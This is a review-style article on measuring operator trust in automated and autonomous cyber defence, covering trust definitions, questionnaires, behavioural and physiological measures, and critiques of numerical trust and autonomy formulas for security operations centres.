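# Measuring operator trust in autonomous cyber defence: behaviour, eye movements and confidence scores

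## Trust, reliance and the operator in automated cyber defence

Automated cyber defence uses software to detect attacks on computer networks and, increasingly, to respond to them. The software works alongside a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The person who supervises the software, often a security analyst, is the operator. Operators leave the software's mistakes uncorrected when they trust it too much, and redo its work or turn it off when they trust it too little. Researchers have tried to measure this trust with questionnaires, records of operators' decisions, and sensors that monitor the eyes, skin, heart and brain. Most of their methods come from aviation, driving and factory control, and they have tested only some of them in security work.

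Autonomous cyber defence, the most complete form of this automation, is software that detects attacks and chooses or carries out responses with little or no human approval. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, interviewed 23 experts, who meant markedly different things by the term, and found no such system in operational use at the time. Most research had gone into detection. The argument for automating the response as well is that it would be faster. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Engineers worked out how to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers a month later.

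Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) developed systems of this kind. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, funded it, and the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the work on defence concepts until the programme ended in March 2025. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) puts research spending at more than £20 million and describes the aspiration as "Full Auto" cyber defence for military platforms. Many of the programme's software agents learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in a simulated network with a numerical reward for good outcomes. One team put its agents into a close replica of a Royal Navy ship's control system. Other researchers built prototypes with several modes of autonomy and had military users evaluate them to learn which modes help to build trust, according to Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential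 of autonomous cyber defence* (2025). Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has also announced a national defence capability built on autonomous agents, which it wants in operation within five years.

### One alert, from detection to closure

Suppose at two in the morning a laptop in an accounts department starts sending data to a server it has never contacted. Software can detect this in two ways. Signature detection compares the traffic with patterns of known attacks, while anomaly detection models the laptop's normal activity and flags departures from it. Either way, the software raises an alert, often with a score for how likely an attack is, called the machine confidence.

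The analyst then performs alert triage, deciding whether to close the alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. This involves looking up who owns the laptop, which program opened the connection and who runs the server. If the connection belongs to a new backup service, the analyst closes the alert. If nobody can explain the traffic, the analyst escalates the alert. A confirmed attack leads to containment (cutting the laptop off from the network), eradication (removing the malicious program) and recovery (returning the laptop to use).

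Software can take over any of these steps, and the person's remaining role varies. The software may recommend cutting off the laptop and wait for a person to approve it with a click. It may close alerts by itself, with an analyst checking a sample of the closures the next day. Or it may cut off the laptop at once and show the action on a screen, where an operator watches and can still override (reverse) it. The arrangement also affects what can be measured. Approval leaves a recorded human decision for every alert, whereas an operator who watches and never steps in leaves no record, and may be content, distracted or asleep.

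Which arrangement suits which action is an open policy question. Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step. But some responses are risky, such as stopping a service or wiping a user's computer, and even human defenders seldom have authority to take them without approval. Lohn and colleagues suggest a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars, with the level set by the complexity of the action and the damage an error would do. Older response tools avoid part of the problem because they follow playbooks, which are fixed rules that people wrote in advance and an operator can read. A learned agent is harder to inspect, so the operator has to judge it by other means.

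### Why most alerts are false

A detector is right when it alerts on a real attack (a true positive) or raises no alert on harmless activity (a true negative). It is wrong when it alerts on harmless activity (a false positive, or false alarm) or misses an attack (a false negative).

Attacks are rare, and their rarity does something surprising to these counts. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Let the detector catch both, and let it raise a false alarm on only one harmless event in a thousand. A day then looks like this:

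| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2 true positives | 0 false negatives |
| Harmless event | 100 false positives | 99,898 true negatives |

The detector is right about 99.9% of events, and still only 2 of its 102 alerts, about 2%, point to an attack. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure for any choice of rates:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

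The share of true alerts here is 0.00002 × 1 ÷ (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.001), or roughly 2%. Raising it to 66% requires a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. At that lower false alarm rate, if the detector caught 70% of attacks instead of all of them, 58% of its alerts would still be true. The "fallacy" in Axelsson's title is the common habit of ignoring the base rate, or how rare the thing sought is, when making such estimates.

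He assumed his inputs for a site with a couple of dozen users rather than measuring them, but he expected the problem to worsen as computers produced more log data. He also expected that operators would learn to ignore all alerts if only a small share were true. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet tested it with intrusion alerts.

An analyst who closed all 102 alerts unread would be right 100 times and miss both attacks, so the rate of correct decisions is a poor measure of whether the analyst treats the detector sensibly. Daily experience also gives operators a lopsided view of the detector, because they see false alarms all day but rarely see the attacks it misses, which raise no alert.

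### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

"The analysts trust the tool" can mean that they think well of it, that they follow it, or that it deserves to be followed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, and much later research uses this definition. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving it to act. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Attempts to compute "trust" from a system's error rates and similar properties concern trustworthiness and do not require an operator.

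A triage analyst meets the definition's conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The analyst is uncertain because there is no time to verify every verdict, and vulnerable because a wrong closure may let an intruder stay and the blame may fall on whoever closed the alert. A laboratory participant who loses nothing by a wrong answer is not vulnerable in this way, so what they report may not be trust in this sense.

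Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust an automated response and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. The other standard source, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), treats trust as an intention, defining it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many questionnaires mix the two ideas, which makes it hard to compare studies that started from different definitions.

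Some philosophers doubt that the word "trust" applies to machines. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes their objection that trust exposes a person to betrayal, and a program without a mind can fail but cannot betray anyone. A related view holds that close monitoring rules out trust, because people cannot be betrayed by something they are watching. That view makes it hard to speak of trust in a SOC, where the operator's job is to monitor. The attitude that Lee and See describe largely avoids the betrayal objection, because it requires only an expectation about outcomes and something to lose.

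Mayer and colleagues proposed that trust rests on three qualities a person looks for in someone else: ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See adapted these for machines as performance, process and purpose.

| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | What an analyst might ask of a triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in the domain | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | How often were its closures right last month? |
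| Integrity: keeping to principles one accepts | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Which evidence does it weigh, and does that make sense for this alert? |
| Benevolence: good intentions towards the person | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether this use falls within their intent | Did its makers design it for networks like this one? |

The match is loosest for integrity and benevolence, which people may not attribute to software at all. Lee and See also report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. An analyst who knows a tool only by its record has little else to judge it by when attackers change their methods and the record is no longer a reliable guide. This is one reason for the interest in explanation within ARCD. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, argues that user trust rests partly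 on an account of why the agent acted and a statement of the limits beyond which users should have less confidence in it. In the table's terms, such explanations address process. Experiments are needed to test whether they improve operators' judgement.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For example, a hypothetical triage tool gives the right verdict on 98 of every 100 phishing alerts but only 70 of every 100 stolen-password alerts. Two analysts both receive 100 alerts of each kind.

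An over-trusting analyst has seen the tool do well on phishing and accepts all its verdicts, including 32 wrong ones, 30 of them about stolen passwords. An under-trusting analyst remembers one embarrassing error, ignores the tool's verdicts and investigates all 200 alerts by hand, which wastes 168 correct answers and a great deal of time. An analyst with calibrated trust would rely on the tool for phishing and check the password alerts closely. How closely to check also depends on the stakes, since even two errors in a hundred may be too many where a single miss could shut down a hospital.

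Operators over-rely on a system when they follow it while it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it while it is right. Older papers call the general patterns misuse and disuse. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) connects them with automation bias, in which people accept a system's recommendation instead of searching for information themselves, and algorithm aversion, a scepticism towards algorithms as such. Lee and See give examples from outside security. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

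Lee and See add two properties of trust that a single score hides. Resolution is how finely trust follows capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The over-trusting analyst in the example lacks functional specificity because they applied an opinion formed on phishing to passwords. A questionnaire with only the question "how much do you trust this tool?" would miss this error, since the analyst's answer might be a fair average for a tool that is excellent at one task and mediocre at another.

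### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough inventory of trust measures. The search for it ended in June 2020 and found about thirty, which the paper groups as behavioural, physiological or self-report, where people answer questions about their trust.

Self-report is the most common. The main questionnaires differ in length and, more importantly, in what they ask about:

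| Questionnaire | Items | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for Trust between People and Automation (Jian and colleagues) | 12 | Trust and distrust, as opposite ends of one scale |
| Human-Computer Trust questionnaire | 25 | Understandability, competence, reliability, attachment, faith |
| Trust in Automation scale (Körber) | 19 | Reliability, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions, trust itself |
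| Trust Perception Scale (Schaefer) | 40, or 14 in a short form | How much of the time the system will behave in given ways; written for robots |
| Trust in Automated Systems Test, TOAST | 9 | Understanding of the system, and its performance |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 | Performance and moral qualities; respondents can skip items that do not fit |
| Trust and self-confidence items (Lee and Moray) | 2 | Trust in the automation, and confidence in doing the task oneself |

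By this description, TOAST measures perceived trustworthiness rather than trust, and Kohn and colleagues classify it that way. Jian's checklist is the most widely used published scale and the most criticised. Critics note that its scores lean positive, that it is less sensitive to differences than some other scales, and that distrust may not be the simple opposite of trust. Researchers use these scales less often than questions they write for their own study, usually a single one. Such a question may work well enough, but its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

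Other questionnaires ask about a person's general disposition to trust machines, before any contact with the system. Their scores predict behaviour less well than one might expect. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests.

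Behavioural measures record what people do. Kohn and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on a recommendation or alarm, from reliance, which is leaving the system alone when it raises none. This section uses "reliance" to cover both. Researchers also count how often people delegate a task, take back control, or double-check the system's work, and they time responses. They treat quick acceptance of a recommendation as a sign of trust. They also treat a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of trust, on the theory that a trusting operator had stopped paying attention, but the evidence for interpreting slow reactions this way is mixed.

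Physiological measures of trust include skin conductance, heart rate, brain activity and eye movements. Gaze serves mainly as a sign of how closely the operator monitors the system. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to other measures, and advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further. Stress and heavy workload also affect both of these signals.

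A good measure of any type has to meet four demands. The most basic is validity, which means that it captures trust and not something that happens to accompany it. Researchers usually test this by comparing measures, and the results are uneven. Stites and colleagues contrast two vehicle experiments. In one, with a self-driving golf cart, self-reports, behaviour and heart measures hardly agreed. In the other, with an automated parking system, people spent more time watching the system they said they trusted less. Neither experiment involved a security task, and the disagreement in the golf cart experiment need not mean that any measure was bad, since people's behaviour can differ from their attitudes.

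Statistical reliability means that a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. Rotter's older scale of trust between people, which Lee and See discuss, had an internal consistency of 0.76 (agreement among its items, where 1 is perfect) and a correlation of 0.56 between tests seven months apart. Internal consistency can't be computed for a single question, which is part of the objection to single-question measures.

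Measures of trust need to be sensitive to change because trust changes with experience. A questionnaire at the end of an eight-hour shift gives one score for all eight hours. Behaviour can be measured many times in a shift, but researchers often average the results. Four acceptances and one refusal become a "trust rate" of 0.8, which does not show when the refusal happened, perhaps just after the tool's first visible mistake.

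Finally, the measure should disturb the work as little as possible. In a study of mental workload, repeatedly giving people a six-item questionnaire raised their workload by 18%. One remedy is to have participants press a button to report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Even this may be too disruptive during a live intrusion.

### One decision, several attitudes

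Alert software in a SOC can log every click without disturbing anyone, but these behavioural records have weak validity as a measure of trust because analysts can make the same click for different reasons. An analyst with sixty alerts waiting at the end of a shift might accept the tool's verdict that one is harmless because they trust the tool, or because the queue is too long to do anything else. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that busy people fall back on automation because they lack mental resources. The analyst may also have reached the same verdict independently, or may trust the tool only moderately but have even less faith in their own judgement of that kind of traffic. Lee and Moray proposed that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, so reliance can rise when self-confidence falls and trust stays the same.

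Rejections are just as ambiguous. An analyst who trusts the tool may still open an investigation because the laptop belongs to the chief executive, and people tend to rely more on themselves when the risk is high. Boredom can also lead to double-checking, which some evidence suggests becomes routine when operators have too little to do. Baltes and colleagues observe that many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the practice of treating the acceptance rate for generated code as a measure of trust.

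Experimenters can partly address this by asking for the person's own verdict before showing the machine's, then counting only the cases where the two differ and the person has to choose. This excludes coincidental agreement. Workload, risk and self-doubt can still influence the choice, and to account for these Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with self-report. The tired analyst, with fifty-nine alerts still to review, would then have two more questions to answer, one about the tool and one about their own confidence.

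## Formulas that express trust as a number

A formula can produce a trust score for every alert without the analyst having to answer any questions. It uses weights to combine properties of the system, such as how often the system's past verdicts were right, into one figure, usually between 0 and 1. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) proposed a detailed scheme of this kind for security work in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*. They calculate trust from three properties of a system, then use that score to calculate how much the system may do on its own. Engineers who build software agents have proposed similar scores for deciding what an agent may access.

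### From psychological constructs to system metrics

Such a formula needs a measurable stand-in for each quality that people look for when they trust something. Mayer and colleagues named ability, integrity and benevolence, and Lee and See's version for machines has performance, process and purpose. Some of these are easy to match to something measurable. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) pairs ability with how well a system does its task, and integrity with whether it keeps to principles of behaviour. In a SOC, doing the task well would mean a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) sorts the factors in earlier trust models by system property. It puts reliability, accuracy and consistency under performance, and explainability, predictability and auditability under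 transparency. It also puts integrity under performance, which differs from the pairing in HCHAC.

A natural metric for process is explanation fidelity, or how closely the system's explanation matches what produced its verdict. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) separates explanations that give testable evidence from stories that only rationalise an outcome. An engineer could test a triage tool by deleting the evidence its explanation cites and checking whether the verdict changes. For purpose, the nearest candidate is a check that the tool is working in the conditions its designers planned for. Al-Refai and colleagues describe safety standards that call for such a check, with a safe fallback when the system leaves those conditions.

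The attempts to measure benevolence come from outside security. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) treats cooperative spacing as a sign of benevolence, smooth control as a sign of ability and proper signalling as a sign of integrity. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026) has a trust formula that subtracts a term for "self-served purpose", which is a weighted sum of transparency and independent oversight. A more transparent system would therefore get a lower trust score, unless high values stand for a lack of transparency and oversight.

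| Construct | Candidate metric in a SOC | Where the pairing comes from | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Detection rate, false alarm rate | Sources pair ability with task performance; the security metrics are an inference | Good, for the kinds of attack in the test |
| Performance | Share of correct verdicts over time, time to respond | Sources name reliability, accuracy and consistency; time to respond is an inference | Good, if the record covers current attacks |
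| Integrity | Share of actions that comply with policy | Sources pair integrity with keeping to principles or rules | Partial |
| Process | Explanation fidelity, completeness of logs | Inference from work on transparency | Partial: a faithful explanation can describe an unsuitable method |
| Purpose | Share of alerts within the conditions the designers planned for | Inference from safety standards | Partial: omits why the designers built the tool |
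| Benevolence | None | Sources offer road spacing and a penalty for self-interest | Poor |

Response time means little without accuracy, since a tool can respond within a second and still cut off the wrong server. Compliance captures only part of integrity, by which Mayer and colleagues meant adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts. A compliance rate measures how often the tool follows a policy, whether or not that person accepts it.

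Benevolence has no good numerical counterpart. An analyst could not tell from a product's logs whether the vendor had tuned it to raise extra alerts and look useful. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, question whether robots on high-risk missions could keep their own goals in line with human values, and leave that job to the people on the team. On that view, a formula should not estimate benevolence at all.

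### The equations for trust, autonomy and human involvement

Mohsin and colleagues calculate trust as

T = α1E + α2P + α3(1 − U)

where E is explainability, P is performance history and U is uncertainty. All of them run from 0 to 1, and the weights α1, α2 and α3 add up to 1. The framework does not specify how to measure E, P or U. With equal weights, three imaginary tools would score as follows:

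| Tool | E | P | U | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanations, mixed record | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Thin explanations, perfect record | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Perfect explanations, always wrong, never in doubt | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 |

The mixed record, (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 3, and the perfect record, (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.8) ÷ 3, both score about 0.77. Whether clear explanations make up for a mixed record depends on who reads them. If P is the share of correct verdicts, the tool with the mixed record is wrong four times in ten. An analyst who must approve each action could use its explanations to catch many of those errors. If the tool closes alerts overnight and nobody reads the explanations, they prevent no errors, and the perfect record matters far more. The right weights depend on how much autonomy the tool has, but the framework uses T to set that autonomy, so calculating T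 would require already knowing it.

A perfect or near-perfect record can also mislead. A tool that closed every alert in Axelsson's example would have a P of 0.98 while missing both attacks. Even an accurate record covers only past attacks, and a good explanation may be the analyst's only way to notice that the tool has misjudged a new one. However, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that trust has never required transparency, and that explanations help only if people trust both the system in general and its explanations in particular. If that is right, E may not deserve a third of the weight.

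A more basic problem with adding is that enough strength in one term can offset any weakness in another, as it does for the tool that is always wrong. Multiplying E, P and 1 − U would instead give that tool a score of 0, the tool with the mixed record 0.43 and the one with the perfect record 0.40. Multiplication is also biased, in this case towards the more balanced tool. Choosing between adding and multiplying means deciding which failures no other strength can offset, and Mohsin and colleagues do not discuss that choice.

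The trust score then feeds an equation for autonomy:

A = 1 − (λ1C + λ2R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, and λ1 and λ2 are weights between 0 and 1. Complexity and risk reduce autonomy, and trust makes the reduction smaller. Mohsin and colleagues divide A into five levels, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. At Level 2 (A of about 0.4 to 0.6), the system waits for approval of critical actions. At Level 3 (about 0.7 to 0.8), it acts alone and calls an analyst for exceptions.

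Suppose a tool with T = 0.77 faces the hardest, riskiest task possible, so that C and R are both 1. If λ1 and λ2 are both 0.5, A is 0.77 and the tool may act alone. If both are 1, A drops to 0.54 and the tool needs a person's approval. The framework gives no values for these weights, even though they determine whether approval is needed. It also doesn't require them to add up to 1, so A can fall outside the scale. With both weights at 1 and T at 0.4, the same task gets an A of −0.2. A trust score of 1 gives full autonomy however complex or dangerous the task is. There are also gaps between the autonomy levels, so an A of 0.65 doesn't belong to any of them.

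Human involvement is simply what remains:

H = 1 − A

In the framework's table of examples, blocking a known malicious address has an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0 and human involvement (H) of 0 to 0.2. Investigating a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the defenders did not know about) has an autonomy of 0.1 to 0.3 and human involvement of 0.7 to 0.9. These figures describe a plan for dividing the work and don't measure what the operator does, because H is the same whether the operator watches every automated action closely or is absent.

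Other proposals describe human involvement more directly. *Recursive Governance* (2026), on agents in finance, defines autonomy levels by what the person reviews: every action before it happens, actions that go ahead unless someone intervenes in time, or a log at the end of the day. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures how many times an agent would have to stop for human confirmation and what share of its tasks it can finish within a given number of stops. Its benchmark assumes that the person always approves, so the results show how often an agent needs people but not how carefully they check.

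### Who sets the weights

Mohsin and colleagues do not set values for α1, α2 and α3. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, publish all ten weights of their Composite Trust Score for AI agents. They give the highest weight, 0.15 each, to preserving the user's original instruction and to the correctness of what the agent's tools return, and the lowest, 0.06, to following the expected steps. They reason that a failure of instruction or tool output spoils everything after it, whereas an unexpected step may do no harm. This justifies the order of the weights but not their sizes, which Nag and colleagues describe as defaults still to be calibrated empirically.

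They also keep an average from hiding a serious weakness. An agent with 95 out of 100 on nine measures and 20 on security would average 89. Their rule caps the total at 30 if the agent scores 29.9 or less on security, execution integrity or faithfulness to what the tools returned. In their tests, five language models got average scores from 22.6 to 95.1. One of the five judged all of them, including itself. A similar cap for low values of P would stop a tool that is always wrong from getting a trust score of 0.67.

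The risk score in *KYA* (2026) accounts for interactions between factors. It is the sum of points for an agent's tools, data and degree of supervision, multiplied by 1.25 if the agent has both an administrator's tool and financial data. Each score comes with a breakdown by factor, so a reviewer can at least see which points to dispute. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026), a design for controlling network access, gives a reviewer less to inspect. A sample prompt instructs a language model that monitors security logs to assign a trust score between 0 and 1, low if it detects an incident and high otherwise, but the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 is undefined.

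*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a more defensible procedure. Security engineers replay past incidents and adjust the weights until the resulting classifications match expert consensus, with a bias towards escalation when uncertainty is high. The score concerns the consequences of a proposed action rather than trust, but a SOC could tune trust weights the same way. It would first have to decide what the score should predict, because the weights that best predict whether a tool's next verdict is right would differ from those that best predict whether analysts trust the tool. Analysts may care a great deal about a clear explanation that has little bearing on accuracy.

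A formula with one fixed set of weights is unlikely to predict people's trust well. VentureBeat's *NIST's proposal to evaluate trust in AI models faces significant challenges* (2021) points out that people weigh qualities differently depending on the task and its risk. For example, 90% accuracy might satisfy someone choosing music but not someone diagnosing cancer. Similarly, operators in a SOC might accept a level of accuracy for filtering spam that they would not accept for shutting down a hospital server.

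### A score without an operator

Mohsin and colleagues define trust as the analyst's confidence in the AI's transparency, competence and reliability, but their equation includes nothing about the analyst. A new recruit, a veteran who has seen the tool fail and an analyst who has never opened it would all have the same T on the same day. Baltes and colleagues explain that in Mayer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a person's propensity to trust affects both their initial trust and how much the other party's qualities change it. In HCHAC, too, the operator has to perceive the performance before it can affect their trust. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that advise on cybersecurity policy, describes a similar sequence in which perceived ability, benevolence and integrity produce a level of trust, which then combines with perceived risk.

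By these accounts T is an estimate of trustworthiness, as are the scores for software agents. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) adds up an agent's recent behaviour, reputation, past performance and compliance, and lets the total decay over time so that past good conduct cannot hide a new attack. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) scores software components by who signed them, what an automatic analysis of their code found, how widely they are used and whether they have a history of vulnerabilities. These may be sensible criteria for granting access, but neither score requires a person to trust anything. The terminology is also confusing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes perceived trust, which is based on users' beliefs, from "demonstrated" trust, which refers to how well the system performs.

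A formula can include the person. America's standards institute, NIST, published a draft in 2021 with separate parts for the user's potential to trust and for the system's trustworthiness as the user perceives it. The equation, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022), is

T(u,s,a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u,s,a))

where u is the user, s the system and a the context of use. UTP, the user trust potential, would cover a person's age, gender, cultural beliefs and experience with AI, according to IAPP's *NIST seeks to quantify user trust in AI* (2021). PST, the perceived system trustworthiness, rests on nine characteristics, which ANSI's *A Matter of Trust* (2021) lists as accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. What matters is whether the user perceives them as good enough for the context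 and its risk.

NIST presented the equation as an illustration, and the draft does not specify the function f in this general form. The page about the draft is now only a historical record. The Future of Life Institute objected that considering one user's trust is not always enough, because when a doctor uses an AI system on a patient's behalf, the patient's trust in the doctor also matters. The same objection would apply to a security company that monitors a hospital's network, because the company's analysts use the tool but the hospital suffers if it fails.

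Mohsin and colleagues observed operators without using the equation. They tested CyberAlly, an assistant built on a language model, in simulated attacks on a port. It worked with a team of defenders while attackers tried to falsify readings from depth sensors, sabotage a conveyor belt for iron ore and disrupt an autonomous train. They report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts checked all of CyberAlly's output at first and later intervened only when necessary, which Mohsin and colleagues interpret as growing trust.

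That interpretation is plausible, but the study reports no trust questionnaire and no values for T, E, P or U. It mentions that analysts reversed some unintended blocks, but not how often. Analysts might also have checked less because they were busy, or because the exercise gave CyberAlly more freedom as it went on. The performance figures suggest that the assistant helped the team, but they do not test whether the formula predicts trust.

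*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) lists a "trust deficit" between operators and AI agents among the main obstacles to adopting agents responsibly. The paper comes from the US Army's cyber research institute and draws on expert discussion rather than an experiment. If a SOC has such a deficit, a score computed from the system alone will miss it, because T can be 0.9 while every analyst ignores the tool.

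### A limit on what the system may do

The best defence of Mohsin and colleagues' score is that it doesn't need to describe anyone's attitude. Their table of examples defines T as the trust required for safe delegation, and they recommend giving a new tool little autonomy at first and expanding it as the tool proves competent. Trustworthiness is the right quantity for that decision, because analysts' fondness for a tool is not a good reason for a SOC manager to let it isolate servers.

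Rearranging the autonomy equation shows how this would work. If K stands for λ1C + λ2R, the combined weight of complexity and risk, the trust score needed for a given level of autonomy is

T required = 1 − (1 − A) ÷ K

Suppose a SOC wants to give a tool an autonomy of 0.9. For an action with K = 0.2, such as blocking an address already known to be malicious, the tool needs a score of 0.5. For one with K = 0.8, perhaps isolating a server that a hospital depends on, it needs 0.875. This also explains why the framework's table lists "low" trust for investigating a zero-day exploit. The task is hard and risky, but people keep most of the work, so the tool needs little trust.

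Used like this, the formula would have two advantages over a manager's impression. The SOC could write it down, audit it and apply it to every tool, and it would automatically lower a tool's autonomy after a run of errors, without waiting for analysts to lose faith. But the score now has to predict safe performance, and nobody has shown that it does. Letting good explanations offset a poor record also becomes more dangerous, because a tool could cross the limit by explaining itself better while making as many mistakes as before. A separate minimum for each property would prevent this and make the weighted sum largely unnecessary.

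Uncertainty is the least reliable input in security work, because attackers try to deceive the system. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) study attacks on AI that identifies objects at sea. They argue that a model's confidence gives limited insight into whether someone is attacking it. They propose a confidence score that takes security into account and draws on several sources, because it is harder to fool a camera, a radar and a ship's radio identification together than to fool one of them. A SOC has the same problem if U comes from the tool's own confidence. An intruder who successfully disguises traffic as a backup could lower U and raise T just when the tool most needs supervision.

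### Comparing the score with the operator's trust

Comparing a trustworthiness score with a separate measure of the operator's attitude could also help to calibrate trust. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that makes this comparison. It estimates the machine's trustworthiness, M, and the person's trust, H (unrelated to the H for human involvement above). It reports over-trust if H exceeds M by more than a set threshold, and under-trust if H falls below M by more than that threshold.

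Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, but not for security tasks. Without their knowledge, an observer sometimes inserted flaws or corrections into the answers and updated M by rating how serious each one was. The estimate H depended mainly on whether participants accepted an answer (effective weight 0.845) and partly on their ratings (0.155). Ding and colleagues chose the parameters for M by judgement during pilot sessions and did not validate them.

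M started at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge that has little to do with classifying evidence in a legal dispute. Every participant therefore began in "under-trust" before asking a question. For one participant in the legal task, H started at 0.658. When the observer inserted a flaw, M fell to 0.730 while H stayed the same, so the gap narrowed from 0.267 to 0.072. By the system's criterion, this participant had become better calibrated, even though they had not reacted to the flaw.

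Across the study, H did not change after 16 of 25 such flaws. Participants may have missed the flaws, noticed them without changing their minds, or changed their minds in ways the estimate did not capture. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but they may be less effective than this suggests, because each correction raised M, which narrows the gap by itself. In three of the six cases, the person's estimated trust also rose. When a standard warning to verify the output was the only intervention, H did not change in 21 of 26 steps with over-trust.

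Ding and colleagues conclude that calibration should depend on the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two computed numbers. This weakens the case for subtracting Mohsin and colleagues' T from an analyst's questionnaire score. Even if both run from 0 to 1, a trustworthiness of 0.7 need not mean the same thing as a self-reported trust of 0.7. An analyst could check calibration without a common scale by testing whether trust is lower for the kinds of alert where the tool has a higher error rate.

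### Choosing measures for the mission

Some researchers don't try to compute one score and instead choose measures to suit the task. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, judged the available measures of trust by eight criteria:

- sensitivity to changes in trust
- diagnosticity, or how well the measure explains why trust is high or low
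- selectivity, or how well it separates trust from things like stress and workload
- how much it disturbs the work
- how often it can take a reading
- reliability
- price
- the time and skill it demands

No measure did well on all of them. Validated questionnaires scored high on diagnosticity, selectivity and reliability but interrupted the task. Records of whether people use the system disturbed nothing and scored low on all three. Heart and skin measures could give readings every second but scored low on diagnosticity and selectivity. These were informal ratings from a review of the literature, which mentions cyber defence as a setting for human-agent teams but takes its examples mostly from robots, vehicles and games. Ficke and colleagues then matched the measures to three research situations:

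| Situation | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| Little interaction with the system, stable trust | Validated questionnaire, use of the system |
| Moderate interaction, some change in trust | Validated questionnaire, single question, use of the system, task-specific actions |
| Constant interaction, rapid change in trust | Single question, use of the system, task-specific actions, heart and skin measures |

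In a SOC, this would mean using a questionnaire and a log of overrides for a tool that closes alerts overnight, and mostly behavioural records during a live intrusion. The choice of bodily signals is less settled than it looks in the table. Ficke and colleagues found enough support for heart and skin measures but wanted more research on eye tracking, which is roughly the reverse of Kohn and colleagues' advice.

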